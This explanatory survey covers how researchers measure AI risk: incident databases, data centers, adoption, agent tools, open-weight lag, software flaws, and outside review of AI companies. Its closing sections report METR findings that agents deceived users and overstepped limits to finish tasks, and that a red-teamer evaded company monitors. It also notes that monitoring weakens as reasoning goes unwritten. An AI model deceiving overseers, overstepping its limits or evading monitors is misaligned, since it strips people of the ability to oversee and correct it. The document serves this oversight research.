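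The severity ratings need particular caution. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several models agreed with the reviewers' final ratings at least that well, but this is a low standard. After the team rewrote its instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level on all five classification schemes, but the team had developed those instructions on the same ten incidents. It plans a larger study. Better models may not solve the problem, because the news reports often leave out the necessary facts. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 entries, concludes that some uncertainty about cause, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

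### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = amount of use × harmful events per use × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of real events that reach the record. Suppose a database receives 200 reports in one year at a reporting rate of 10%, which implies 2,000 events. The next year it receives 300 reports, but the reporting rate has risen to 20%, which implies 1,500 events. Reports rose by half while events fell by a quarter. If use also tripled, the risk per session fell by three quarters.

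| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 200 | 300 |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 20% |
| Events | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Sessions | 10 million | 30 million |
| Events per million sessions | 200 | 50 |

The error can also go the other way. If the reporting rate had instead fallen from 20% to 10%, the same reports would imply that events had tripled, from 1,000 to 3,000.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages an incident must pass to enter a database, which help explain a low reporting rate. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize AI's part in it, make a record and report it. The people running the database then have to pick up the report and judge it within scope. An incident with a 70% chance of passing each stage would have only about a 12% chance of passing all six. A shocking chatbot answer that goes viral in America is much more likely to be recorded than harm from a credit-scoring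 model that penalizes certain neighborhoods in a country where few journalists write in English, since the model's victims may never learn that software was responsible.

Epidemiologists sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two lists. If one list has 200 cases, another has 100 and 40 appear on both, the first list seems to catch 40% of cases, which implies about 500 in total. This works only if being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely on news coverage, so famous cases tend to appear in both. Comparing them this way would therefore underestimate the number of missing cases.

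### A method from disease surveillance

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies didn't know how many people were infected, so they often based decisions on their judgment of which phase an outbreak had reached. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (April 2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues propose making the same judgment about each kind of AI harm.

| Phase | What it means |
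|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case, though cases may exist |
| Rare occurrence | Cases are sporadic, with a very low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Cases grow faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | Cases continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
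| Rare and mitigated | Controls keep cases infrequent and mild |

A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for instance if a control stops working. To place a harm in a phase, the researchers first correct for late reports. If half of a typical month's incidents reach the database within six months, then a month that ended six months ago and has 40 reports so far will probably end up with about 80. They then divide the estimated total by a measure of use and adjust for swings in media attention.

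Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check AI incident records against another source. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision and the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, over 85 months for which both records were available. The database had no incidents in 46 of those months, even though the state recorded at least one collision every month. When the researchers assigned phases to each record separately, the phases matched in only 13 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. Reporting delays did not explain the difference.

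Dividing by miles driven also changed the trend. The database's incident count stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. But the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

Mengesha and colleagues provide stronger evidence from federal crash reports, which rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that self-driving cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the number of reports per million miles fell by about 42%, from 9.4 to 5.5. The 2025 mileage is a rough estimate based on industry figures and announcements by the robotaxi company Waymo, but the rate still fell as long as the true figure was above about 108 million.

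Abraham and colleagues conclude that software cannot determine the phase from news reports alone, and that experts should decide with the data as one input. To show how, they used the database to identify three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the appearance of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Anyone who follows the industry would already know about these events, so this is weak evidence that experts can determine the phase this way. A panel that judged the phases without seeing the state's records would be a better test.

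Deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings made with AI, have no measure of use equivalent to miles driven. To analyze 296 deepfake incidents, Abraham and colleagues instead counted the stars, a kind of bookmark, that users had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving each star's weight every two years. After they also adjusted for Google searches, the adjusted signal rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, while the raw count began rising sharply only in 2023. This pattern held when they varied the settings, but stars measure interest among programmers, many of whom may never make a deepfake. The researchers accept that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the true risk.

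The full six-phase rules classify deepfakes as "endemic and mitigated". The researchers instead used "endemic and unmitigated" in their main analysis because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level. That judgment may be sensible, but a regulator would respond quite differently to the two labels.

The press is quick to report such conclusions. Early in 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues note that four days later *The Guardian* reported this as the finding of a study.

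### Which way is a harm moving?

An analyst using the classification framework from Mengesha and colleagues first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful events to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and uses the changes to put the harm in one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
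| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Direct measurements are the best evidence, followed by combinations of partial sources and then expert estimates. If the range that experts consider plausible spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst calls the harm unclassifiable.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had 4 million chatbot conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose by two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to 33%. The harm counts as "mitigating" because the share fell.

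Those shares are probably too high, because they come from OpenAI's tests on especially challenging conversations and the researchers applied them to every such conversation, challenging or not, with every chatbot. If the tests overstate the problem by the same factor in both years, the direction of change is still right. The researchers' own model gave a weight of 59% to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating".

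The framework does worst on deliberate harm. Attackers don't disclose how often they use AI, and their failed attempts usually go unreported, so cyberattacks on large financial firms and deepfake scams were both unclassifiable. This is a serious limitation because the MIT tracker shows that a growing share of incidents are intentional.

The researchers also consulted 42 AI risk and safety professionals between January and April 2026. Many relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches, and found it hard to tell whether a given type of incident was becoming more common. Some compliance teams in financial services depended on news links that colleagues shared. Beyond the project's own aims, the professionals most often asked for more incident data and better ways to filter it. They also lacked a shared set of incident types, and said they would trust published trends only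 if the methods were open and stayed the same.

A follow-up survey of 44 people is harder to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues say that respondents found it difficult to know which harms were growing, but on the published scale, 23 rated this easy or very easy and only 13 rated it hard or very hard. The scale's labels may be reversed. A clearer result is that 40 of the 44 said they needed better methods for tracking change.

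### Searching public posts for unreported cases

People often describe AI failures online without telling a journalist or reporting them to a database. Researchers, including some at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have therefore searched public posts for incidents. Such a search might collect posts that mention an AI product and a sign of trouble, such as deleted files or an ignored instruction. A language model can screen the posts before people check the most promising ones. Searching posts could be especially useful for finding near misses, because someone may post about an agent that almost deleted a folder even though no newspaper would cover it.

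The main danger is false positives, which are posts that the search wrongly flags as incidents. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 posts describe real incidents, and a screening model catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 real incidents and 999 false alarms, so about 8% of the flagged posts will describe real incidents.

False positives can also make a stable problem appear to grow. If people publish 300,000 posts the next year and real incidents stay at 100, the same model will flag 3,089 posts, nearly three times as many as the year before. Human reviewers can remove many of these errors, but they often have only a screenshot, which may be a joke or a fake, or may omit the instruction that caused the behavior. Atherton and McGregor rank first-hand social media posts last among their preferred sources and advise editors to avoid screenshots whose origin they cannot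 trace.

Even a perfect search for AI incidents would find only those that people notice and choose to share. It can supply leads and show that a type of failure exists, but it cannot show how common the failure is unless researchers also know how many people used the product.

### What reporting leaves out

Sidhu and colleagues found gaps at every stage, from defining incidents to analyzing them. Definitions differ on whether to include near misses, and there is no agreed way to count repeated failures. If one faulty update makes an assistant give 10,000 customers the same harmful advice, that could count as one incident or as thousands.

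No widely adopted system collects reports of near misses involving AI, although other high-risk industries routinely collect them. Companies' automatic monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They see a significant gap in the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting, and propose guidelines and a reporting template.

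New laws focus on frontier models, the most advanced and expensive ones. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this focus misses much of the risk. Their October memo responds to a New York law that covers models based on how much money and computing power went into training them. A cheaper model can still do serious damage if it works as an agent with access to bank accounts or other computers. Matias and Zhang would therefore consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

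Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and use AI. Their case is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model usually can't see what happens on other people's machines, so requiring only developers to report will miss many incidents. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread.

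Frontier companies miss incidents too. Matias and Zhang note that after OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security test in summer 2026, developers found similar cases at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. They also warn that models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. They call for common standards for incident reports and investigations, less burdensome ways to report, and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

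A wider duty to report incidents would produce more reports, which Sidhu and colleagues warn would mean more work for the companies that file them and the officials who read them. The amount of computing used in training is also easier to check than how independently an agent acts. A narrower first step would be to require reports from businesses that let agents spend money, change records or control other systems, whichever model they use. The number of reports would probably jump when such a rule took effect, even if AI had become no more dangerous, so regulators would need to collect figures on agent use from the same businesses from the start.

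## How do researchers track the spread of AI and society's dependence on it?

Researchers also track quantities such as computing power, adoption and unpatched software flaws, because model tests and incident records don't measure how far AI has spread or how much people depend on it. Each quantity is an indirect measure of something harder to observe and can change for reasons unrelated to risk.

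### Computing power and data centers

Developers need specialized chips to train AI models and to run them, so a growing supply of chips allows both more capable models and more use of them. Companies rarely publish how many chips they have, but the data centers that house them are hard to hide.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group finds and measures these sites. The group starts with news reports, company announcements and satellite images. It looks for three features that distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It also reads permits, which often list the generators because diesel engines pollute the air.

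The cooling units matter most because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Epoch AI estimates the power available to the computing equipment, called IT power, as follows:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. If images show 100 cooling units that can each remove 1.2 megawatts (MW) of heat, and the overhead is 1.2, IT power is 100 MW. Epoch AI then divides by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power for supporting equipment. If a chip draws 1 kilowatt and the equipment adds 74%, the building can hold about 57,000 chips.

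About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for this building means roughly 71 to 140 MW. Larger mistakes are possible. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's staff first misidentified the type of cooling and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building that size.

Epoch AI's database covers 96 data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. With cooling and other overheads, they could draw 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. But Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that the database captured only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The world total could therefore be 1.3 to 3.3 times the recorded amount, a much wider range than for a single building. When Epoch AI adds a site that has been running for a year, the recorded total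 rises even though the world's capacity has not changed. Analysts can avoid mistaking such additions for new growth by dating each site from when it began operating.

Power is also an imperfect guide to computing capacity. The site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic has the most IT power, but SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 36% more computing capacity because its chips do more computation per watt. Trackers also disagree with each other. *Data Centers 2026*, from the newsletter datacenterrichness, notes that Epoch AI found New Carlisle to be the first site to reach 1 GW, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Outsiders can't easily work out why the two differ because SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

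Even a perfect count of chips wouldn't show how they are used. Companies often keep secret who rents a data center, and researchers can't tell from satellite images whether the chips are training a new model or running one for customers. Better software can also get more out of the same chips, so risk could grow while power use stays flat.

### Adoption surveys

Surveys of workers and firms give a rough measure of exposure. Their results can differ severalfold in the same month because researchers ask different questions. Of 1,000 office workers, for example, 500 might have used AI at work in the past year and 250 in the past week, while 100 use it every day. Adoption would then be 50%, 25% or 10%, depending on the question.

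Adoption rates also depend on whether researchers count firms or workers. If 10 firms with 1,000 employees each use AI and 90 firms with 10 employees each don't, only 10% of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 92% of the workers. Even the 92% could overstate use, because a firm may call itself a user when a single team has tried AI. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics, has taken adoption rates from the consulting firm McKinsey's company surveys, so those rates depend on how McKinsey words its questions.

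Managers may not know how much AI their companies use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight* reports that the security vendor Reco found no oversight of 80% of the AI tools in its data from large enterprises. Reco has a commercial interest in the problem, but managers who don't know about unapproved use would underreport AI use in surveys.

A bigger weakness for tracking risk is that surveys often fail to distinguish chatbots from agents, as *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) points out. Someone who asks a chatbot to reword an email and someone who lets an agent pay invoices would both count as users, although a mistake by the agent could cost far more.

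### Counting the tools that agents use

Stein, a researcher at AISI and the University of Oxford, instead counted agents' tools, the extra software an agent needs to read a calendar, control a browser or send money. Most developers connect these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024. They publish the tools in packages called MCP servers.

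Stein searched GitHub and the Smithery registry, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard entries that weren't MCP servers. This left 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers. The model then sorted the tools into three groups: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

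The share of downloads that are action tools is a useful indicator because an agent that can only read a database can't delete it. That share rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Monthly downloads of all tools rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, and the number of servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 to 1,578. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, such as running computer systems, but finance had more high-stakes tools than the overall pattern predicted.

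These are large changes, but downloads don't directly measure use. An agent can download a tool once and use it thousands of times, while a company that sets up a new virtual computer for every job may download the same tool each time. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and those figures exclude many tools that run remotely. They also overrepresent programmers. Computer and mathematical work accounted for 92% of downloads, compared with 52% of use through Anthropic's developer interface and 36% on its Claude.ai chatbot. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, rather than what businesses routinely use.

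Totals from different searches can't be combined to show a trend. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security firm Island examined 475,865 tools in August 2026. That is 2.7 times Stein's total, but Island may simply have searched more widely.

The method may also become less useful. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. An agent can use a browser to book a table or empty a bank account, so researchers learn little about the risk from knowing that it has one. Agents may also write their own tools as they need them and never publish them. AI already helped create at least 62% of new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

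### How far behind are open-weight models?

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so it can monitor users, block accounts or withdraw the model. None of this is possible with an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. The time open models take to catch up with closed ones therefore indicates how soon a dangerous ability will be available without restrictions.

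To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, researchers give an open model and several older closed models the same tasks. They find the closed model with the most similar results and count the months between the two release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applies this method to GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag was four months. In longer simulated attacks, it performed like Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so the lag was just under seven months. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months. Lyptus Research separately estimated a lag of about 5.7 months, The Decoder reported.

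AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it ran fewer kinds of them. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The figure applies only to closed models that open models have already matched. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed unusually large gains in April 2026, and AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will match them.

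A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open models are closer to the leader in ability. In 2025 AISI estimated that models' time horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every eight months, so a model eight months behind the leader would have had half its time horizon. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a model five and a half months behind would have about 44% of the leader's horizon, a slightly wider gap in ability despite the shorter lag.

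For defenders, the lag in months matters more. They can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an unrestricted equivalent. If a hospital needs six months to replace a vulnerable system, a nine-month lag leaves it three months to spare, while a five-month lag leaves it exposed for a month. Defenders who have to wait for access to the closed model have even less time.

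### Unrepaired software flaws

Software flaws are a good test of whether researchers can track a growing stock. Security researchers number publicly recorded flaws in a catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches for flaws. But APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) notes that changes in reporting also contributed to the increase earlier in the year.

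These figures count newly recorded flaws. They don't show how many flaws exist or remain unrepaired. If AI finds a flaw in ten-year-old software, the flaw was there all along. Its discovery makes people safer if the maintainers repair it first, and less safe if attackers learn of it first.

According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, and the share stayed near that level as the total grew. At a constant 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws would double with the total, from about 670 out of 48,150 to about 1,400 out of 100,222. The actual increase seems to have been smaller, because the share was higher in the first half of 2025, at 1.9%. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while recorded flaws grew by 45%, according to The Next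 Web. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, which VulnCheck describes as in line with 2024 and 2025.

Google, however, reported that exploitation had grown by almost 100%, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). Google and VulnCheck may count different events over different periods, and both can count only detected attacks. VulnCheck's data are good evidence that attacks haven't grown as fast as discoveries, but they can't show that attacks are holding steady.

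Anthropic's public ledger gives more detail on repairs. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to look for software flaws. Anthropic reports many of the flaws its models find to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, and lists them in the ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reviewed the ledger in November. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) explains that 217 of the 7,349 entries were marked fixed and that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. The rest were duplicates, had been withdrawn or had not yet been reported.

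Garrity (2026) had made the same counts for VulnCheck in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so readers can see the backlog grow.

| | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 421 | 629 |

The last two rows differ because they use different definitions. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have released a repair, and that only 217 of them are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Maintainers therefore repaired either 15 or 208 flaws in about two months, depending on the measure. Anthropic sent them nearly 2,800 more reports in that time, so the backlog grew either way.

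Many of these reports may not describe dangerous flaws. Anthropic (2026) sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, and acknowledges that some may be false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity, with nine still to assess. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them.

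The ledger can also make repair look slower than it is, because it leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners fix in their own products. But a released patch protects only people who install it. The number of unrepaired flaws is therefore a better measure of maintainers' workload than of danger. To estimate danger, researchers would also need each flaw's age, its confirmed severity and the number of computers still running the faulty version.

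The open-weight lag makes the age of a flaw especially important. If open models took seven months to match Mythos Preview, attackers would have had an unrestricted equivalent by November 2026, while thousands of flaw reports were still unresolved. New AI software also adds flaws. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers at Alt Security found dozens in software built around MCP, and that many remained unrepaired in late November.

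### Dependence and the loss of human influence

Adoption figures show who uses AI, but they don't show how well people would manage without it. An organization could measure this dependence by switching its AI off for a day. For example, a hospital might use AI to process all of its 200 daily scans. If it could process 160 without AI this year but only 80 in three years' time, the number of scans missed in a day's outage would triple from 40 to 120, while its adoption rate stayed at 100%.

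*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes indicators of human influence over society as a whole. Several have obvious weaknesses.

| Proposed indicator | What it stands for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Human control of the economy | Managers may approve AI's choices without reading them |
| Share of popular content made mainly by AI | Human influence on culture | People and AI often write together |
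| Complexity of legislation | Whether people can understand their laws | Laws can grow more complex without AI |

Few of these indicators have a baseline measurement from before AI became widespread. Companies didn't routinely record how many major decisions people made without software, and it isn't obvious what counts as one decision. If a survey found that AI makes 20% of major decisions today, researchers couldn't tell how much that share had changed. Some decisions were already automated, since banks were using automatic credit scores long before chatbots.

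Another kind of baseline is what would have happened without AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for one person who takes advice from an AI system. In simplified form:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what they can expect to achieve after relying on the AI

Both terms measure value by the person's original goals. If someone could have achieved 100 units of value alone but can now expect 90, the index is 10. If good advice raises the expected value to 120, the index is −20. The index is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same person's life without AI. Researchers could randomly give AI to some people and not others, but they can't do this with a whole society.

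The amount of advice people take from AI is a poor measure of how much it disempowers them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that deferring to AI is disempowering only if the AI distorts people's view of reality or leads them to judgments and actions that aren't authentically their own. A patient who follows sound medical advice from an AI, for example, may not be disempowered at all.

A single score for society also doesn't show who has lost influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong human influence, and acknowledges that the scale doesn't specify how influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could mean that everyone has lost half their influence or that half the population has lost all of it. Deciding which kinds of influence matter is partly a moral question, so better data alone won't determine the score.

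*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority, and it suggests studies that follow the same systems over time. Those studies would be most useful if they began while organizations still had staff who could do the work without AI. A hospital that has already lost those staff, for example, can no longer measure what it could do with them.

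## How can outsiders learn what is happening inside AI companies?

Surveys and download counts cover AI that the public can use, but some of the most important use happens inside the companies that build the models, often with models they have not released. Researchers call this in-house use internal deployment. Outsiders can learn about it only from what companies publish, what they show to invited assessors and what employees reveal.

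### Why use inside the company matters

A company may use a new model for months before customers get it. METR's estimates since 2024 imply that time horizons double about every three months. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months, its staff could be using agents with twice the time horizon of the best public model, and tests at release would detect any danger three months late. METR's *Updates* (2026), a dated list of its publications, includes a January 2025 argument that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing them just before release isn't enough.

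Internal use can also give a model unusual access, because staff may let agents work on the systems that train the next model. This matters most if the model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges that misalignment it knows about, or that appears only in certain contexts, is less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through the company's internal use.

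AI can also speed up the development of more capable AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its production software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

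Public data can miss an acceleration in AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with one jump, at Claude Mythos. Adding the scores of unreleased models shows a continuing acceleration.

### What each kind of evidence allows outsiders to check

| Evidence | What outsiders can check | Who can hold material back |
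|---|---|---|
| Assessment with access to non-public information | Assessors can compare a company's claims with its data and models | The company |
| Outside review of a company's report | Reviewers can check the argument and sometimes part of the evidence | The company |
| A company's report alone | Readers can check whether the reasoning holds together | The company |
| A whistleblower's account | It depends on the documents that come with it | The whistleblower |

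An assessor who has seen a company's confidential data knows more than any reader of the company's report, but readers have to trust the assessor because they can't check that data themselves.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that a company would never show an assessor. Their reports are a poor way to track risk over time, though, because people come forward when something alarms them, not at regular intervals. A whistleblower may also have seen only one team's work. If two employees speak out this year and none next year, conditions may have improved, or the remaining staff may be more afraid of losing their jobs.

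### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Developers publish system cards that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover its models over a period of time. The 186-page August report covers February to July 2026 and includes some unreleased models.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's report uses eight claims to reach a conclusion about the overall level of risk. For example, Anthropic claims that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the damage. This structure lets critics identify the weakest step. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. The report includes a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review isn't independent.

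*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside reader's summary, describes the changes since the previous edition. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised its risk rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons, after discovering an eleven-month gap in its automatic safeguards. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" too, but with less confidence than before, because models were passing nearly all of its most concrete tests.

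The safeguard gap shows that a published rating can rise without risk having risen that month. The weakness was there all along, so Anthropic's earlier rating was too low. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the company for disclosing alarming facts it could have kept quiet, on the assumption that it isn't leaving out the worst ones. Readers cannot test that assumption from the company's report alone.

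Reviewers can learn somewhat more. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the conclusions about automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe as very low, partly based on a staff survey. METR found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and their framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

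METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A summary that mentioned only METR's agreement would make the report look much stronger than METR found it.

A reviewer may also leave important questions unexamined. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other projects. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

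Outside reviewers can face even tighter terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and couldn't check it against the company's records. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

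### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR proposed to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers February 16 to March 16, 2026.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The companies also answered requests for information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report, which the companies had no right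 to approve.

METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organized the evidence by means, motive and opportunity.

"Means" covers what agents were able to do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes results from four of METR's own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges. When software could easily check their progress, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. On one benchmark, they recreated complex programs without seeing the original code. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a lasting rogue deployment would need.

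Motive covers whether agents might try. METR collected cases from public reports, companies' private disclosures and agents' cheating in its own tests. It rated each case on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and how much it did to avoid detection. An agent that openly used a forbidden tool would rate high on the first scale and low on the second.

On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. This is reassuring only if someone would have noticed such a case. If monitors had a 10% chance of catching each such attempt, there would be about a 35% chance that they would miss all of the first ten.

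Opportunity covers whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. Companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behavior, but their quality varied. To test Anthropic's defenses, a METR employee spent three weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the employee's notes would have caught the employee almost immediately. The models of early 2026 had to do their hardest thinking in writing, so METR concluded that getting past the monitors would be very hard for them.

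That argument becomes weaker if models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and AISI has since found that models are getting harder to monitor. In October 2026, METR also described a similar three-week test at OpenAI, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

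The amount of effort a company would need to stop a rogue deployment is a promising measure to track. If routine monitoring would have been enough in March but a special investigation would be needed by December, the margin of safety has shrunk, even if no rogue deployment has occurred. The word "plausibly" is less useful for tracking change because it could describe a 10% chance in one assessment and a 50% chance in the next.

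METR acknowledges the pilot's weaknesses. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company began and then left. Companies could also remove or anonymize their own information, and METR noted this only when it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

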